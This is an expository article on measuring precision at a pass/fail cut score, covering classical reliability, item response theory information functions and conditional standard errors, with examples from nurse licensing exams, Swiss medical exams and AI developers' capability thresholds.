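# Measurement precision at the cut score, and how to concentrate a test's information there

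## Tests that end in a decision, and the model of ability behind them

Many of the tests studied in psychometrics, the theory of educational and psychological testing, exist to pass or fail examinees. Such a test consists of items, which are single scored questions or tasks. Its makers use the answers to infer an ability, which nobody can observe directly. The examinee may be a person or, more recently, an AI model. The cut is the point on the scale of scores or of ability at which the decision changes. A measurement error of a given size often changes the outcome for an examinee close to the cut but rarely for one far from it. Precision at the cut therefore matters more for the decisions than average precision, and the two can differ a great deal.

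The NCLEX, the licensing examination for nurses in the United States, is a large test of this kind, run by the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN). According to NCSBN's *Number of Candidates Taking the NCLEX Examination and Percent Passing* (2025), 83,428 people took the version for registered nurses in the first three months of 2025, and 71.59% of them passed. NCSBN's *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)* defines the passing standard as "a cut point along an ability range". In early 2025 that point was 0.00 logits for registered nurses. The logit is the usual unit of an ability scale. A candidate whose true ability is −0.05 is below the standard and one at +0.05 meets it, though hardly anyone could tell them apart by their work on a ward. When a candidate's ability is very close to the standard, the computer keeps giving items until it reaches the maximum number, and the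 result then depends only on which side of 0.00 the final estimate falls.

People chose the cut score, and NCSBN's *Passing Standard* describes how the board reviews it every three years, weighing a panel of judges' verdict, past results, and a survey of employers and educators, among other evidence. Whether the cut is in the right place is a separate question from whether the exam can distinguish the people above it from those below.

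AI developers now make decisions of the same form. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or authority has said that safeguards or decisions must change. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an AI model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment at the level below, "High", and during development as well at Critical.

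In August 2026 an AI model was close to that line. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold.

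AI developers measure a model's capability with a suite, which is a set of tasks. For its automated evaluations, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, levels of performance that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. An indicative threshold is a cut on a score scale, much like the pass mark on the nursing exam, but the parallel has limits. The score does not settle the matter alone, because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, also weighs other evidence. The capability threshold is also defined only in words, so someone has to decide what score corresponds to "many" systems or to a "hardened" one. Still, both organisations take a quantity that varies by degrees and treat examinees differently depending on which side of one point they fall.

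### Why one reliability figure says little about the cut

Test makers commonly report a test's precision as a single number, its reliability. The idea comes from classical test theory, which treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E, or X = T + E. The true score is the average score an examinee would get over many equivalent versions of the test. Reliability is the share of the variance in a group's observed scores that comes from differences in true scores. A reliability of 0.90 means that error accounts for a tenth of that variance.

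Cronbach's alpha is the most widely used estimate of it, because a single sitting of the test is enough to compute it. For a test of k items,

α = (k / (k − 1)) × (1 − (sum of the item variances) / (variance of the total score)).

Alpha is high when examinees who do well on one item tend to do well on the others, because the total score then varies far more than it would if the items were uncorrelated. Multiplying the standard deviation of the total scores by √(1 − α) gives the standard error for the whole test, which is the same for every examinee.

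In an invented exam with 100 equally difficult items and a pass mark of 60, three-quarters of the examinees are strong, with an expected score of 96, and the rest have an expected score of exactly 60. If each answer is a separate draw with the examinee's own chance of success, alpha is 0.96, which would please most test makers, and the standard error for the whole test is 3.0 points. But the standard error is √(100 × 0.96 × 0.04), or 2.0 points, for a strong examinee and √(100 × 0.60 × 0.40), or 4.9 points, for an examinee at the pass mark. The whole-test figure understates the error at the pass mark because it averages over all examinees, and the strong ones, whose result was never in doubt, outnumber the others three to one.

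If a different group takes the same 100 items, and half of the group has an expected score of 55 and half 65, alpha drops to 0.51. An examinee at the pass mark still has a standard error of 4.9 points. Alpha falls because these examinees differ less from one another, so error makes up more of the variance in their scores.

Hambleton and Jones (1993), in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*, point out that reliability and the classical item statistics depend on the sample of examinees used to compute them. They add that classical theory does not require equal error at every score, since some classical models let the error vary with the true score. So the problem is the single summary figure more than the theory. Alpha is reasonable to report for ranking a broad population, but for a pass mark the useful quantity is the conditional standard error, which is the standard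 error for examinees at a given level.

### The two-parameter logistic model

Calculating a test's precision at a chosen level of ability requires a statistical model that relates ability to the chance of passing each item. Item response theory provides such models. Hambleton and Jones trace it to Frederic Lord's doctoral thesis, published as a monograph in 1952. Allan Birnbaum introduced the logistic form in technical reports in 1957 and 1958, but most readers know it from his chapters in a 1968 textbook by Lord and Melvin Novick. The first of those chapters is *Some Latent Trait Models* (1968).

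In the two-parameter logistic model, the chance that an examinee of ability θ passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The difficulty b is the ability at which an examinee passes the item half the time. It is on the same scale as θ, so an item can be half a logit too hard for an examinee. The discrimination a determines how steeply the chance of passing rises around b. At θ = b the curve has slope a/4, which for a = 1 is 25 percentage points per logit.

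Rearranging the formula gives ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b). The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of passing, which is where the name "logit" comes from. With a = 1, each logit of ability multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, so an examinee one logit above an item's difficulty has odds of 2.72 to 1, or a 73% chance of passing. With a = 2, each logit multiplies the odds by 7.4.

Three invented items illustrate what the two parameters do. Suppose the cut is at θ = 0, and one examinee is at the cut, one a logit below it, and one a logit above it.

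| Item | a | b | Chance at θ = −1 | Chance at θ = 0 | Chance at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| B | 1 | −2 | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 5% | 27% | 73% |

For item C at the cut, a(θ − b) = 2 × (0 − 0.5) = −1, and 1 / (1 + e¹) = 0.27. Item B is easy for all three examinees. Its pass rate rises only 22 points over the two logits centred on the cut, so a correct answer is weak evidence of which side of the cut someone is on. The pass rate rises 46 points for item A and 68 for item C, which is steeper. Birnbaum expressed this difference exactly with the item information function.

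Multiple-choice items need a third parameter, the guessing parameter c, which is the chance that an examinee of very low ability answers correctly. The formula becomes P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))), and the chance of a correct answer at θ = b rises from one half to (1 + c)/2. Hambleton and Jones note that free-response items do not need c.

Older texts write the exponent as −Da(θ − b), with D = 1.7. An earlier model used the cumulative normal curve where Birnbaum used the logistic one. With D = 1.7 the two curves never differ by as much as 0.01 in probability, so psychometricians could keep their old values of a in the new model. The formula used here sets D = 1, so a discrimination from a text that uses 1.7 has to be multiplied by 1.7. The steepest item in a 12-item example of Hambleton and Jones has a = 1.85, which would be about 3.1 in the units of the table if that value assumes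 D = 1.7.

Researchers in the 1960s disagreed about whether items need separate discriminations. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch had published a model in which items differ only in difficulty and all have the same discrimination, which makes it simpler and reduces the data it needs. Birnbaum answered with figures from the Educational Testing Service on five tests of English that 3,805 examinees had taken. For each item he had the correlation between passing that item and the total score, a rough classical counterpart of discrimination. Within each test these correlations had a standard deviation of 0.09 to 0.12, whereas sampling error in a group that large would produce only about 0.016 to 0.019. Even without the highest and lowest 5% of items, the correlations ran from about 0.31 to 0.67. This is good evidence that multiple-choice items on paper differ in discrimination, but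 it does not show how much other kinds of tasks differ.

The numbers on the ability scale are partly a matter of convention. The formula uses only the difference θ − b, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any predictions. A score of 0.00 logits on the nursing exam therefore marks a position relative to the items, not an absence of nursing ability. Birnbaum went further and pointed out that we can choose the shape of one item's curve freely, because that choice defines the scale. The curves of all the other items are then empirical claims that data can refute. A capability threshold stated in words, such as OpenAI's Critical level, has no position on such a scale until someone ties it to items of known difficulty.

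### Local independence and the chance of a wrong decision

Extending the model from single items to a whole test requires one more assumption, local independence, which means that at a given ability, passing one item does not change the chance of passing another. The chance of any pattern of answers is then the product of the chances of the individual answers. An examinee at θ = 0 passes both A and B with probability 0.50 × 0.88 = 0.44, and passes A and B but fails C with probability 0.50 × 0.88 × 0.73 = 0.32.

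Local independence applies only among examinees of the same ability. In a group of mixed ability the items are correlated, because able examinees tend to pass all of them. If half the examinees are at −1 and half at +1, 39% of the group pass item C, compared with 55% of those who passed item A. Local independence holds if ability fully explains that correlation. It fails when items share something else, as when two questions use the same reading passage or two hacking tasks depend on the same software tool. An examinee who misreads the passage gets both questions wrong. Such a pair supplies less evidence than two independent items, so a calculation that treats them as independent overstates the test's precision.

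Under this assumption, we can compute the chance of a wrong decision at any ability. Birnbaum gave tests two purposes, estimating an examinee's ability and classifying examinees with acceptably small chances of error. For classification, he considered labeling everyone above a certain score "high" and everyone else "low". When all the items have the same curve, an examinee's score follows a binomial distribution, as in the invented exam with 100 items and a pass mark of 60.

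If those items have a = 1, an expected score of 60 corresponds to an ability 0.41 logits above the items' difficulty, which is the cut on the ability scale. An examinee with an expected score of 65 is 0.62 logits above the difficulty, or about 0.2 logits above the cut, and deserves to pass but fails about one time in eight. An examinee with an expected score of 55 deserves to fail but passes about 18% of the time. An examinee exactly at the cut passes about half the time, and more precision barely changes that. More precision does make the risk of a wrong decision shrink faster as ability moves away from the cut. With 400 of the same items and a pass mark of 240, the examinee 0.2 logits above the cut would fail less than 2% of the time.

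## How each item adds precision at some abilities and not at others

Lengthening the invented exam from 100 items to 400 made wrong decisions much rarer because all the added items had a difficulty close to the cut. If the 300 new items had been so easy that everyone near the cut answered them correctly, the decisions would have stayed about as uncertain as before. Item information measures how much one item narrows the ability estimate for a test-taker at a given ability, and we can compute it from the item's a and b.

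### From the slope of an item's curve to its information

Birnbaum reached the idea in *Some Latent Trait Models* by way of confidence intervals. Suppose examinees of ability θ have an average score μ(θ), and their scores vary around it with standard deviation σ(θ). A test maker converts a score into an ability by finding the θ whose average score matches it. If scores are typically 5 points off and the average score rises by 25 points per logit, the ability estimate is typically off by 5/25 = 0.2 logits. In general the error is σ/μ′, where μ′ is the slope of the average score. Birnbaum inverted this ratio, squared it, and called the result the information in the score:

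I(θ) = μ′(θ)² / σ(θ)².

A single item is a test with two possible scores, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Its average score is P and its variance is P(1 − P), so its information is

I(θ) = P′(θ)² / (P(1 − P)).

In *A Use of the Information Function in Tailored Testing*, Samejima cites this form from a later chapter by Birnbaum in the same textbook.

For the two-parameter logistic model we need the slope P′. Differentiating P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))) gives

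P′ = a × exp(−a(θ − b)) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))².

One factor of 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))) is P itself, and what remains besides a is 1 − P. So P′ = aP(1 − P). Squaring this and dividing by P(1 − P) leaves

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

The product P(1 − P) is largest at P = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and falls to 0 as P approaches 0 or 1. We therefore learn almost nothing from an item that the examinee is sure to pass or fail. For example, an examinee whose ability is five logits above the difficulty of an item with a = 1 passes it 99.3% of the time, and someone one logit less able passes it 98.2% of the time. A pass raises the odds that an examinee is the more able of the two by only about 1%.

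We would learn much more from a failure, because it is 2.7 times as likely from the weaker examinee. But the stronger examinee fails this item less than once in a hundred attempts, and information is an average over both outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The item's information is 0.0066, so about 38 such items provide as much as one item at the examinee's own level.

### Adding up the items of a test

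Under local independence, the variance of a sum of answers is the sum of their variances, so we can go from one item to a whole test by adding up the items' contributions. If we score the test by giving each passed item points equal to its discrimination a, each item adds a × P′ = a²P(1 − P) to the slope of the average score and a² × P(1 − P) to the variance. Both amounts equal the item's information. If the item informations sum to I, the slope and the variance of the score both equal I, and the information in the score is I²/I = I.

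So the information in a test is the sum of the informations in its items. As a function of ability, this sum is the test information function. The standard error of the ability estimate is σ/μ′ = √I / I, or

standard error = 1/√I.

This error is in logits. The error of a raw score rises where this one falls. Each item in the invented exam contributes 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 units of information at the cut, so 100 items give 24 units and a standard error of 0.20 logits, and 400 items give 96 units and a standard error of 0.10 logits.

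The three invented items from earlier differ in difficulty and discrimination, so their information changes a good deal between the cut at θ = 0 and an ability two logits lower.

| | a | b | Information at θ = 0 | Information at θ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.105 |
| Item B | 1 | −2 | 0.105 | 0.250 |
| Item C | 2 | 0.5 | 0.786 | 0.027 |
| All three | | | 1.141 | 0.382 |
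| Standard error | | | 0.94 | 1.62 |

At θ = 0, item C's information is 2² × 0.269 × 0.731 = 0.786. Item C supplies 69% of the test's information at the cut and 7% of the information two logits below it. Adding a second copy of item C would reduce the standard error at the cut from 0.94 to 0.72, whereas a second copy of item B would reduce it only to 0.90. For examinees around θ = −2, copying item B would improve precision more.

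Linacre (2006), in *Computer Adaptive Tests (CAT), Item Selection, Standard Errors and Stopping Rules*, calculated how many items a test needs to reach a given standard error when every item has a = 1 and the examinee has the same probability of passing each one. A standard error of 0.2 logits requires a total information of 25.

| Chance of passing each item | Distance between ability and difficulty (logits) | Information per item | Items needed |
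|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 105 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.21 | 120 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.16 | 157 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.09 | 278 |

A small mismatch between an item's difficulty and a test-taker's ability reduces precision only slightly. If items are 0.4 logits too easy or too hard, it takes 105 of them to give the same precision as 100 perfectly matched items. The number needed then rises quickly with the mismatch, and exceeds 2,500 for items with a 99% pass rate.

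All these totals depend on local independence. If two items are so alike that anyone who passes one passes the other, their joint score has twice the slope of a single item's score but four times the variance, so the pair gives only as much information as one item. More generally, if two items have the same curve and their answers have a correlation r among examinees of equal ability, the pair gives 2/(1 + r) times the information of one item. With r = 0.5, the pair is worth 1.33 items, but adding the two items' information would count it as 2.

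Unlike reliability, the test information function does not depend on which group takes the test. Samejima considered this such a large advantage that she called reliability "a dead concept in test theory". That seems too strong when the aim is to rank a particular group.

### A steeper item gives more information over a narrower range

Since P(1 − P) is at most 0.25, an item's information is at most a²/4, which it reaches at θ = b. Doubling the discrimination quadruples this maximum.

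The area under the curve grows more slowly than its height as a increases. The curve's formula, a²P(1 − P), equals a × P′, so the area is a times the total rise of P along the ability scale. P rises from 0 to 1, so the area is a. Changing the difficulty slides the curve along the scale without changing its height or area.

The height of an item's information curve grows with a² and its area only with a, so its width shrinks in proportion to 1/a. Information stays above half its peak over a range of 3.5/a logits, which is 3.5 logits for a = 1 and 1.8 for a = 2. If two such items have the same difficulty b, the steeper one gives four times as much information at b. The two give equal information 1.66 logits from b, and the flatter item gives more beyond that. Three logits from b, the flatter item gives more than four times as much.

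So the steepest item is not always the best choice. Veerkamp and Berger make this point in *Optimal Item Discrimination and Maximum Information for Logistic IRT Models* and derive the discrimination that gives the most information when examinees can guess. Without guessing, the best discrimination is about 2.4 divided by the distance between ability and difficulty, which gives a = 2.4 for an item one logit away from the examinee and a = 1.2 for an item two logits away.

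Birnbaum also considered the extreme case in which a is infinite. The chance of passing the item is then 0 for everyone below b and 1 for everyone above it. Louis Guttman had built a method for scaling attitudes on items of this kind. One such item at the cut would classify every examinee without error but reveal nothing else about them. Real items do not discriminate this sharply, but the case shows why high discrimination is valuable when a test maker knows exactly where the cut is, and risky when the item's difficulty is uncertain.

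### What guessing costs

Birnbaum explained the guessing parameter c by supposing that an examinee either knows the answer, with a probability K given by the curve without guessing, or guesses and is right with probability c. The probability of a correct answer is then P = c + (1 − c)K. Random choice among five options would make c = 0.2, and among four, 0.25. Birnbaum added that the formula can fit the data even if examinees do not think this way.

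Putting this P into the definition of item information gives

I(θ) = a²K(1 − K) × (1 − c)K/P.

The part before the multiplication sign is the information the item would give without guessing. The part after it is a fraction below 1, which is smallest for examinees of low ability because most of their passes are guesses. For c = 0.25 and a = 1, an item two logits below the examinee's ability loses 27% of its information to guessing, and an item two logits above it loses 74%.

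As guessing does more damage on the low side of the difficulty, the peak moves upward. Lord (1980), in *Applications of Item Response Theory To Practical Testing Problems*, derived its position, which is

θ = b + (1/a) × ln((1 + √(1 + 8c)) / 2).

With c = 0.25, an item's information peaks 0.31/a above b, at the ability where an examinee answers correctly 68% of the time. The peak is about 0.155a², 38% lower than the 0.25a² it would reach without guessing. A test made of such items must be about 62% longer to reach the same standard error as a test without guessing, even when every item is at its best position. The loss at the peak is 32% with five options and 64% for true-or-false items (c = 0.5). Guessing also reduces the area under the information curve, from a to 0.54a when c = 0.25.

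The opposite problem occurs when even very able examinees sometimes fail an item, through a slip or a misprint. Magis (2013), in *A note on the item information function of the four-parameter logistic model*, models this with a fourth parameter, an upper limit on the chance of passing that can be below 1. Suppose the limit is 0.95 and nobody guesses. An item with a = 1 then loses about 10% of its information for an examinee at its difficulty, but 53% for an examinee three logits above it. When slips are possible, easy items measure able examinees even less precisely than the two-parameter formula suggests.

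### Why a count of passes loses information

The score that gives each passed item a points is the sum Σa·u, where u is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In the two-parameter model this one number contains everything that the answers reveal about ability. To see why, multiply the chances of the individual answers, as local independence allows, and collect the terms. Birnbaum found that the chance of any pattern of answers splits into three factors:

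(product of all the 1 − P) × exp(θ × Σa·u) × exp(−Σa·b·u).

The first factor is the same for every pattern of answers, and the last does not depend on θ. Only the middle factor depends on both the pattern and θ, and the pattern affects it only through Σa·u. Two examinees with the same Σa·u on the same test therefore get the same estimate of θ, whichever items they answered correctly.

Difficulty plays no part in the weights. Items A and B both have a = 1, so an examinee who passes only the harder item A gets the same score of 1 as an examinee who passes only the easier item B. The first examinee's success on the harder item is offset by failing the easier one. At every ability, passing only item B is 7.4 times as likely as passing only item A. Because this ratio is the same for strong and weak examinees, knowing which one of the items an examinee passed does not help to distinguish them.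 Difficulty still matters for converting the score into an ability, and for comparing people who took different items.

The conversion usually goes through the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the ability at which the observed answers are most probable. In this model it is the θ that solves

Σa·P(θ) = Σa·u,

so that the expected weighted score equals the observed one. On the three-item test, an examinee who passes only item A or only item B has a weighted score of 1 and an estimate of −1.17. An examinee who passes only item C has a weighted score of 2 and an estimate of 0.07. A plain count gives all three of them one pass and puts the same ability on them, though the cut at 0 lies between the two estimates.

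Birnbaum gave a more extreme example of four items, two with a = 100 and two with a = 1, so the possible weighted scores are 0, 1, 2, 100, 101, 102, 200, 201 and 202. The two steep items determine the broad order of the examinees, and the flat ones only break ties. A count of correct answers would treat passing both flat items as equal to passing both steep ones.

A count of correct answers loses more information the more the items' discriminations differ. The general definition of information, μ′²/σ², applies to any score, and for a count it gives (Σa·P(1 − P))² / ΣP(1 − P). For the three-item test at the cut this is 1.01, compared with 1.14 for the weighted score, a loss of 11%. On a longer test with every item exactly at the cut, half with a = 0.5 and half with a = 1.5, the loss is 20%, and the test would need a quarter more items to compensate. If all items have the same discrimination,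 as in Rasch's model, the count loses no information. The gains from weighting also depend on the test maker knowing the values of a, which in practice are estimated with error.

When examinees can guess, no fixed set of item weights is best for everyone. The best weight becomes a / (1 + c × exp(−a(θ − b))), which depends on θ, the ability the test is meant to measure. For an item with a = 1 and c = 0.25, the weight is 0.97 for an examinee two logits above the item's difficulty, 0.80 for one at the difficulty, and 0.35 for one two logits below it. A weak examinee who answers a very hard item correctly was probably lucky, so the answer deserves less credit.

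### Short tests and perfect scores

The formula 1/√I is an approximation that becomes accurate as a test accumulates information. To see how much information is enough, Samejima simulated 100 maximum-likelihood estimates at a single ability and compared their spread with the normal curve that the formula predicts. She used information values of about 7.4, 12.4, 17.3, 21.8 and 22.1, and the fit was fairly good in the cases she plotted. Statistical tests at information values of 16, 20 and 25 also found no significant departure. A small simulated adaptive test agreed less well with the formula, with error variances of 0.010 and 0.022 in two sessions where the formula predicts 0.040, but its ten examinees are too few to prove much. The lowest information value she examined, 7.4, is about three times what ten items with a = 1 can supply.

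The approximation breaks down on a very short test. The three-item test has only five possible weighted scores, from 0 to 4, and so only five possible estimates. Three of them are −1.17, 0.07 and 0.87, and the other two are infinite. The estimate is the ability at which the expected weighted score equals the observed one, and no finite ability gives an expected score of exactly 0 or 4. An examinee who passes all three items therefore gets an estimate of plus infinity, and one who fails all three gets minus infinity. An examinee exactly at the cut gets an infinite estimate 16% of the time, and an examinee at −2 fails all three items 44% of the time. The standard errors of 0.94 and 1.62 in the table describe a bell-shaped spread of estimates, which a test this short cannot produce.

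Samejima notes that in the logistic model without guessing, the likelihood has a unique finite maximum for every pattern of answers except all passes and all fails. With guessing, this is no longer guaranteed, and some patterns give the likelihood more than one local maximum. A pass can also make the ability estimate less certain. For c = 0.25, this happens when the item is more than 0.69/a logits too hard for the test taker, because the pass could easily be luck. Item information doesn't show either problem, because it averages over passes and fails and is never negative.

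Longer tests also produce perfect scores if they are too easy for the examinee. Someone two logits above the difficulty of ten identical items with a = 1 has a 28% chance of answering all ten correctly. A perfect score gives no ability estimate, so more than a quarter of such examinees would have none. The formula still gives a standard error of 0.98 logits at that ability, which makes the test seem imprecise but usable.

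One remedy is to assume a distribution of abilities in the population and combine it with the answers, an extension Birnbaum published in 1967. The estimate for a perfect score is then finite, but it depends largely on the assumed distribution. If abilities follow a normal distribution centred on the difficulty of the ten items, the most probable ability after someone passes all ten is 1.6 logits when the standard deviation is 1, and 2.6 logits when it is 2.

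Birnbaum's chapter also describes reporting ability as a lower confidence limit, which needs no such assumption. An examinee 1.05 logits above the difficulty of the ten items would pass all of them 5% of the time, and anyone less able would do so more rarely. Ten passes therefore support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the examinee is at least 1.05 logits above the items, but they put no upper limit on the examinee's ability. A perfect score is good evidence that the examinee belongs above a cut one logit above the difficulty of the items, but it isn't enough to decide whether the examinee belongs above a cut three logits above it.

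## Why raw scores and ability estimates show opposite patterns of error

On a typical test, the standard error of a raw score is largest in the middle of the scale and shrinks towards both ends, while the standard error of an ability estimate follows the opposite pattern. For example, the most common formula for the error of a raw score gives a perfect score a standard error of zero, even though a perfect score puts no upper limit on the examinee's ability. A test maker who looks up the precision at a cut score can therefore get opposite impressions from the same answers, depending on which standard error they use.

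### The binomial error of a raw score

In 1955 Lord suggested treating an examinee's raw score as a binomial count, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Suppose a test maker draws k items at random from a very large pool, and the examinee would pass a proportion p of that pool. The score X then varies around kp with variance kp(1 − p). Nobody knows p, but X/k estimates it, and putting X/k in its place gives a variance of X(k − X)/k. On average this is slightly too small, by a factor of (k − 1)/k, so the formula divides by k − 1 instead:

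standard error = √(X(k − X)/(k − 1)).

On a test of 40 items, a score of 20 has a standard error of √(20 × 20/39), or 3.2 points. The standard error falls to √(36 × 4/39), or 1.9 points, at a score of 36, and to 1.0 point at a score of 39. The error shrinks near the top because the score has little room to vary.

Lord's *Standard Errors of Measurement at Different Ability Levels* (1984) compares the formula with three other methods of estimating the error at a chosen ability or cutting score from a single sitting. The methods differ in detail but give the same general pattern of error. In *A Comparison of Five Methods for Estimating the Standard Error of Measurement*, Feldt, Steffen and Gupta (1985) found that, with all five methods, error was largest near the middle of the score scale and fell sharply near the extremes. They thought this was probably true of most standardized tests, though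 tests built on other principles might behave differently.

### Correcting for tests built to a plan

Test makers usually build stratified tests, with a fixed number of items from each topic or level of difficulty, rather than drawing all the items at random. Every version of a stratified test has the same mix of items, so chance differences in which items an examinee gets add less to the error than the binomial formula implies.

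Livingston's *Estimation of the Conditional Standard Error of Measurement for Stratified Tests* (1981) derives a formula for the error at the passing score of such a test. He wanted one because real pass–fail tests tend to be like the invented exam in the first section, where most examinees score 80–90% and the passing score is around 60–70%.

The usual way to allow for strata is the compound binomial model, which applies the binomial formula within each stratum and adds up the variances. Suppose an examinee correctly answers 17 of 20 easy items and 3 of 20 hard ones. Each set contributes a variance of 17 × 3/19 = 2.7, so the standard error of the total score is √5.4, or 2.3 points. Treating all 40 items as one random draw would give 3.2 points.

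Lord's 1984 paper also contains a simpler adjustment, Method IV, which multiplies every binomial error by one constant, chosen so that the errors fit the test's overall reliability. Nelson (2007), in *Some Issues Related to the Use of Cut Scores*, worked through a test of 70 items with 609 examinees and an alpha of 0.83. At a pass mark of 49, the whole-test standard error is 3.32 points, Method IV gives 3.47 and the binomial formula gives 3.86. With the Method IV figure, a 95% confidence interval around a score of 49 runs from 42.2 to 55.8, or about 60% to 80% correct. At a pass mark of 35, the Method IV error would be 3.79.

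There is some direct evidence that the corrected errors are closer to the truth. Nelson describes a 1984 study in which Feldt compared his compound binomial errors with those from Thorndike's method, which assumes no binomial distribution. Thorndike's method splits each examinee's answers into two parallel half-tests and measures how much the halves differ among examinees with the same score. With more than 15,000 examinees, the two sets of errors were nearly the same. The simple binomial errors, which Nelson added to the comparison, were considerably higher except at extreme scores. The simple formula is still valid for estimating how much a score would vary if the next version were a fresh random draw from the pool.

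### The test characteristic curve connects the two scales

The test characteristic curve gives the expected raw score at each ability. It is the sum of the items' chances of success, T(θ) = ΣP. Local independence makes the variance of the score ΣP(1 − P), so the raw-score error for an examinee of ability θ is √ΣP(1 − P). The previous section showed that dividing the error of a score by the slope of its average converts it into an error in logits. For a count of correct answers, the average is the test characteristic curve, so

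ability error = √ΣP(1 − P) / T′(θ).

The effect of the division can be seen in a hypothetical test of 40 items with a = 1, eight at each of the difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The errors are symmetric around θ = 0.

| Ability θ | Expected score | Raw-score error (points) | Slope (points per logit) | Ability error (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 2.61 | 6.83 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 26.7 | 2.52 | 6.35 | 0.40 |
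| 2 | 32.4 | 2.22 | 4.92 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 36.3 | 1.72 | 2.97 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 38.4 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 0.84 |

From θ = 0 to θ = 4, the raw-score error falls by about half, but the slope falls by almost four-fifths. One raw point corresponds to 0.15 logits in the middle of the scale and 0.70 logits at θ = 4. The scores of very able examinees hardly vary, but they also hardly change with ability, and the second effect is larger. When every item has a = 1, the slope equals the raw-score error variance, ΣP(1 − P), so the ability error is exactly 1 divided by the raw-score error and rises wherever the raw-score error falls.

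By 1950, Lord had shown in *Properties of Test Scores Expressed as Functions of the Item Parameters* that the error of a raw score is smallest for the examinees among whom the test discriminates least. He also showed that the expected score is never a linear function of ability. If it were, its slope would be constant, and the errors of raw scores and ability estimates would follow the same pattern.

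The ability error is smallest in the middle only because the items in this example are centred there. If every item were three logits harder, the pattern of ability error would shift three logits up the ability scale, but the largest raw-score error would still be at a score of 20.

The table also shows why a fixed set of items has a smaller raw-score error than the binomial formula gives. At θ = 0, the examinee's average chance of answering an item correctly is 50%, so the binomial variance is 40 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10. The variance for these items is 10 minus the sum of the squared differences between each item's chance and the average chance, which is 10 − 3.17 = 6.83. The binomial variance is larger by 3.17 because it treats the items as a random draw, and one draw might contain more easy items than another.

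### Carrying a cut from one scale to the other

A raw pass mark corresponds to the ability at which the test characteristic curve reaches it. For a pass mark of 28 on the invented test, solving T(θ) = 28 gives θ = 1.21. The raw-score error there is 2.47 points and the curve's slope is 6.12 points per logit, so the ability error is 2.47 / 6.12 = 0.40 logits.

Test makers can use the same conversion to keep a standard constant when the items change. If every item on a second version is half a logit harder, an examinee at θ = 1.21 has an expected score of 24.8, so a pass mark of 25 on that version requires about the same ability as 28 on the original.

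Since the curve always rises, an examinee above the cut on one scale is above it on the other. The risk of a wrong decision is also the same, because converting ability to raw score multiplies both the distance from the cut and the standard error by the slope of the curve. For example, an examinee half a logit above the cut is about 3 raw-score points above it, and each distance is 1.2 standard errors on its own scale.

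An error quoted without the examinee's distance from the cut is misleading. If the test maker raised the pass mark from 28 to 36, the raw-score error at the cut would fall from 2.5 points to 1.8, which looks like an improvement. But the ability error would rise from 0.40 logits to 0.56, and an examinee half a logit above the new cut would be only 0.9 standard errors above it. The test would separate people around the new pass mark less well than around the old one.

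The two patterns come from the difference between the raw-score and ability scales, since classical theory and item response theory can each supply errors on either scale. Woodruff, Traynor and colleagues (2013), in *A Comparison of Three Methods for Computing Scale Score Conditional Standard Errors*, computed errors on the scale used for reporting scores on one form of the ACT, an American college admissions test. They used one method from classical theory, one from item response theory and one from a more flexible binomial model, and the three gave comparable results. Some writers attribute the patterns to the theories instead. Lertap's *Conditional SEMs (csem1 report)*, the documentation of a test-analysis program, contrasts classical errors that are greatest in the centre with item response theory errors that are lowest there.

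### Conditional reliability in 32 medical exams

An error of 4 points means something different on a test of 50 items than on one of 150. To compare exams, Raju and colleagues proposed in 2007 a standardized version of the conditional standard error, called conditional reliability:

conditional reliability = (S² − SE²) / S².

S² is the variance of the examinees' scores, and SE is the standard error at a given score, in the same units as the scores. The result is the reliability the test would have if every examinee had as much error as those at that score.

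Lahner, Schauber and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement precision at the cut score in medical multiple choice exams*, calculated the standard error at the pass mark for 32 end-of-term exams from 2016 at three Swiss medical schools. The exams covered the first to the fifth year of study and had an average of 103 items and 264 examinees. The schools set pass marks based on exam content, and these averaged 56.6% of the maximum score. To calculate the classical standard error, the researchers applied the binomial formula to raw scores. For item response theory, they used 1/√I on the ability scale, from a model in which all items have the same discrimination.

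| Conditional reliability | Binomial error, raw scores | Item response theory, ability scale |
|---|---|---|
| At the cut, mean of 32 exams | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| At the cut, lowest and highest exam | 0.52 and 0.96 | 0.79 and 0.94 |
| At 95% correct, mean | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| At the cut, exam with the widest range of scores | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| At the cut, exam with the narrowest range of scores | 0.56 | 0.83 |

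Overall reliability averaged 0.85 under both classical test theory and item response theory, so it would not have revealed any difference between them. At the cut score, 97% of the exams had a conditional reliability above 0.8 under item response theory, but only 30% did under the classical formula. A school that required 0.8 at the cut score would approve nearly all of these exams or reject most of them, depending on the formula.

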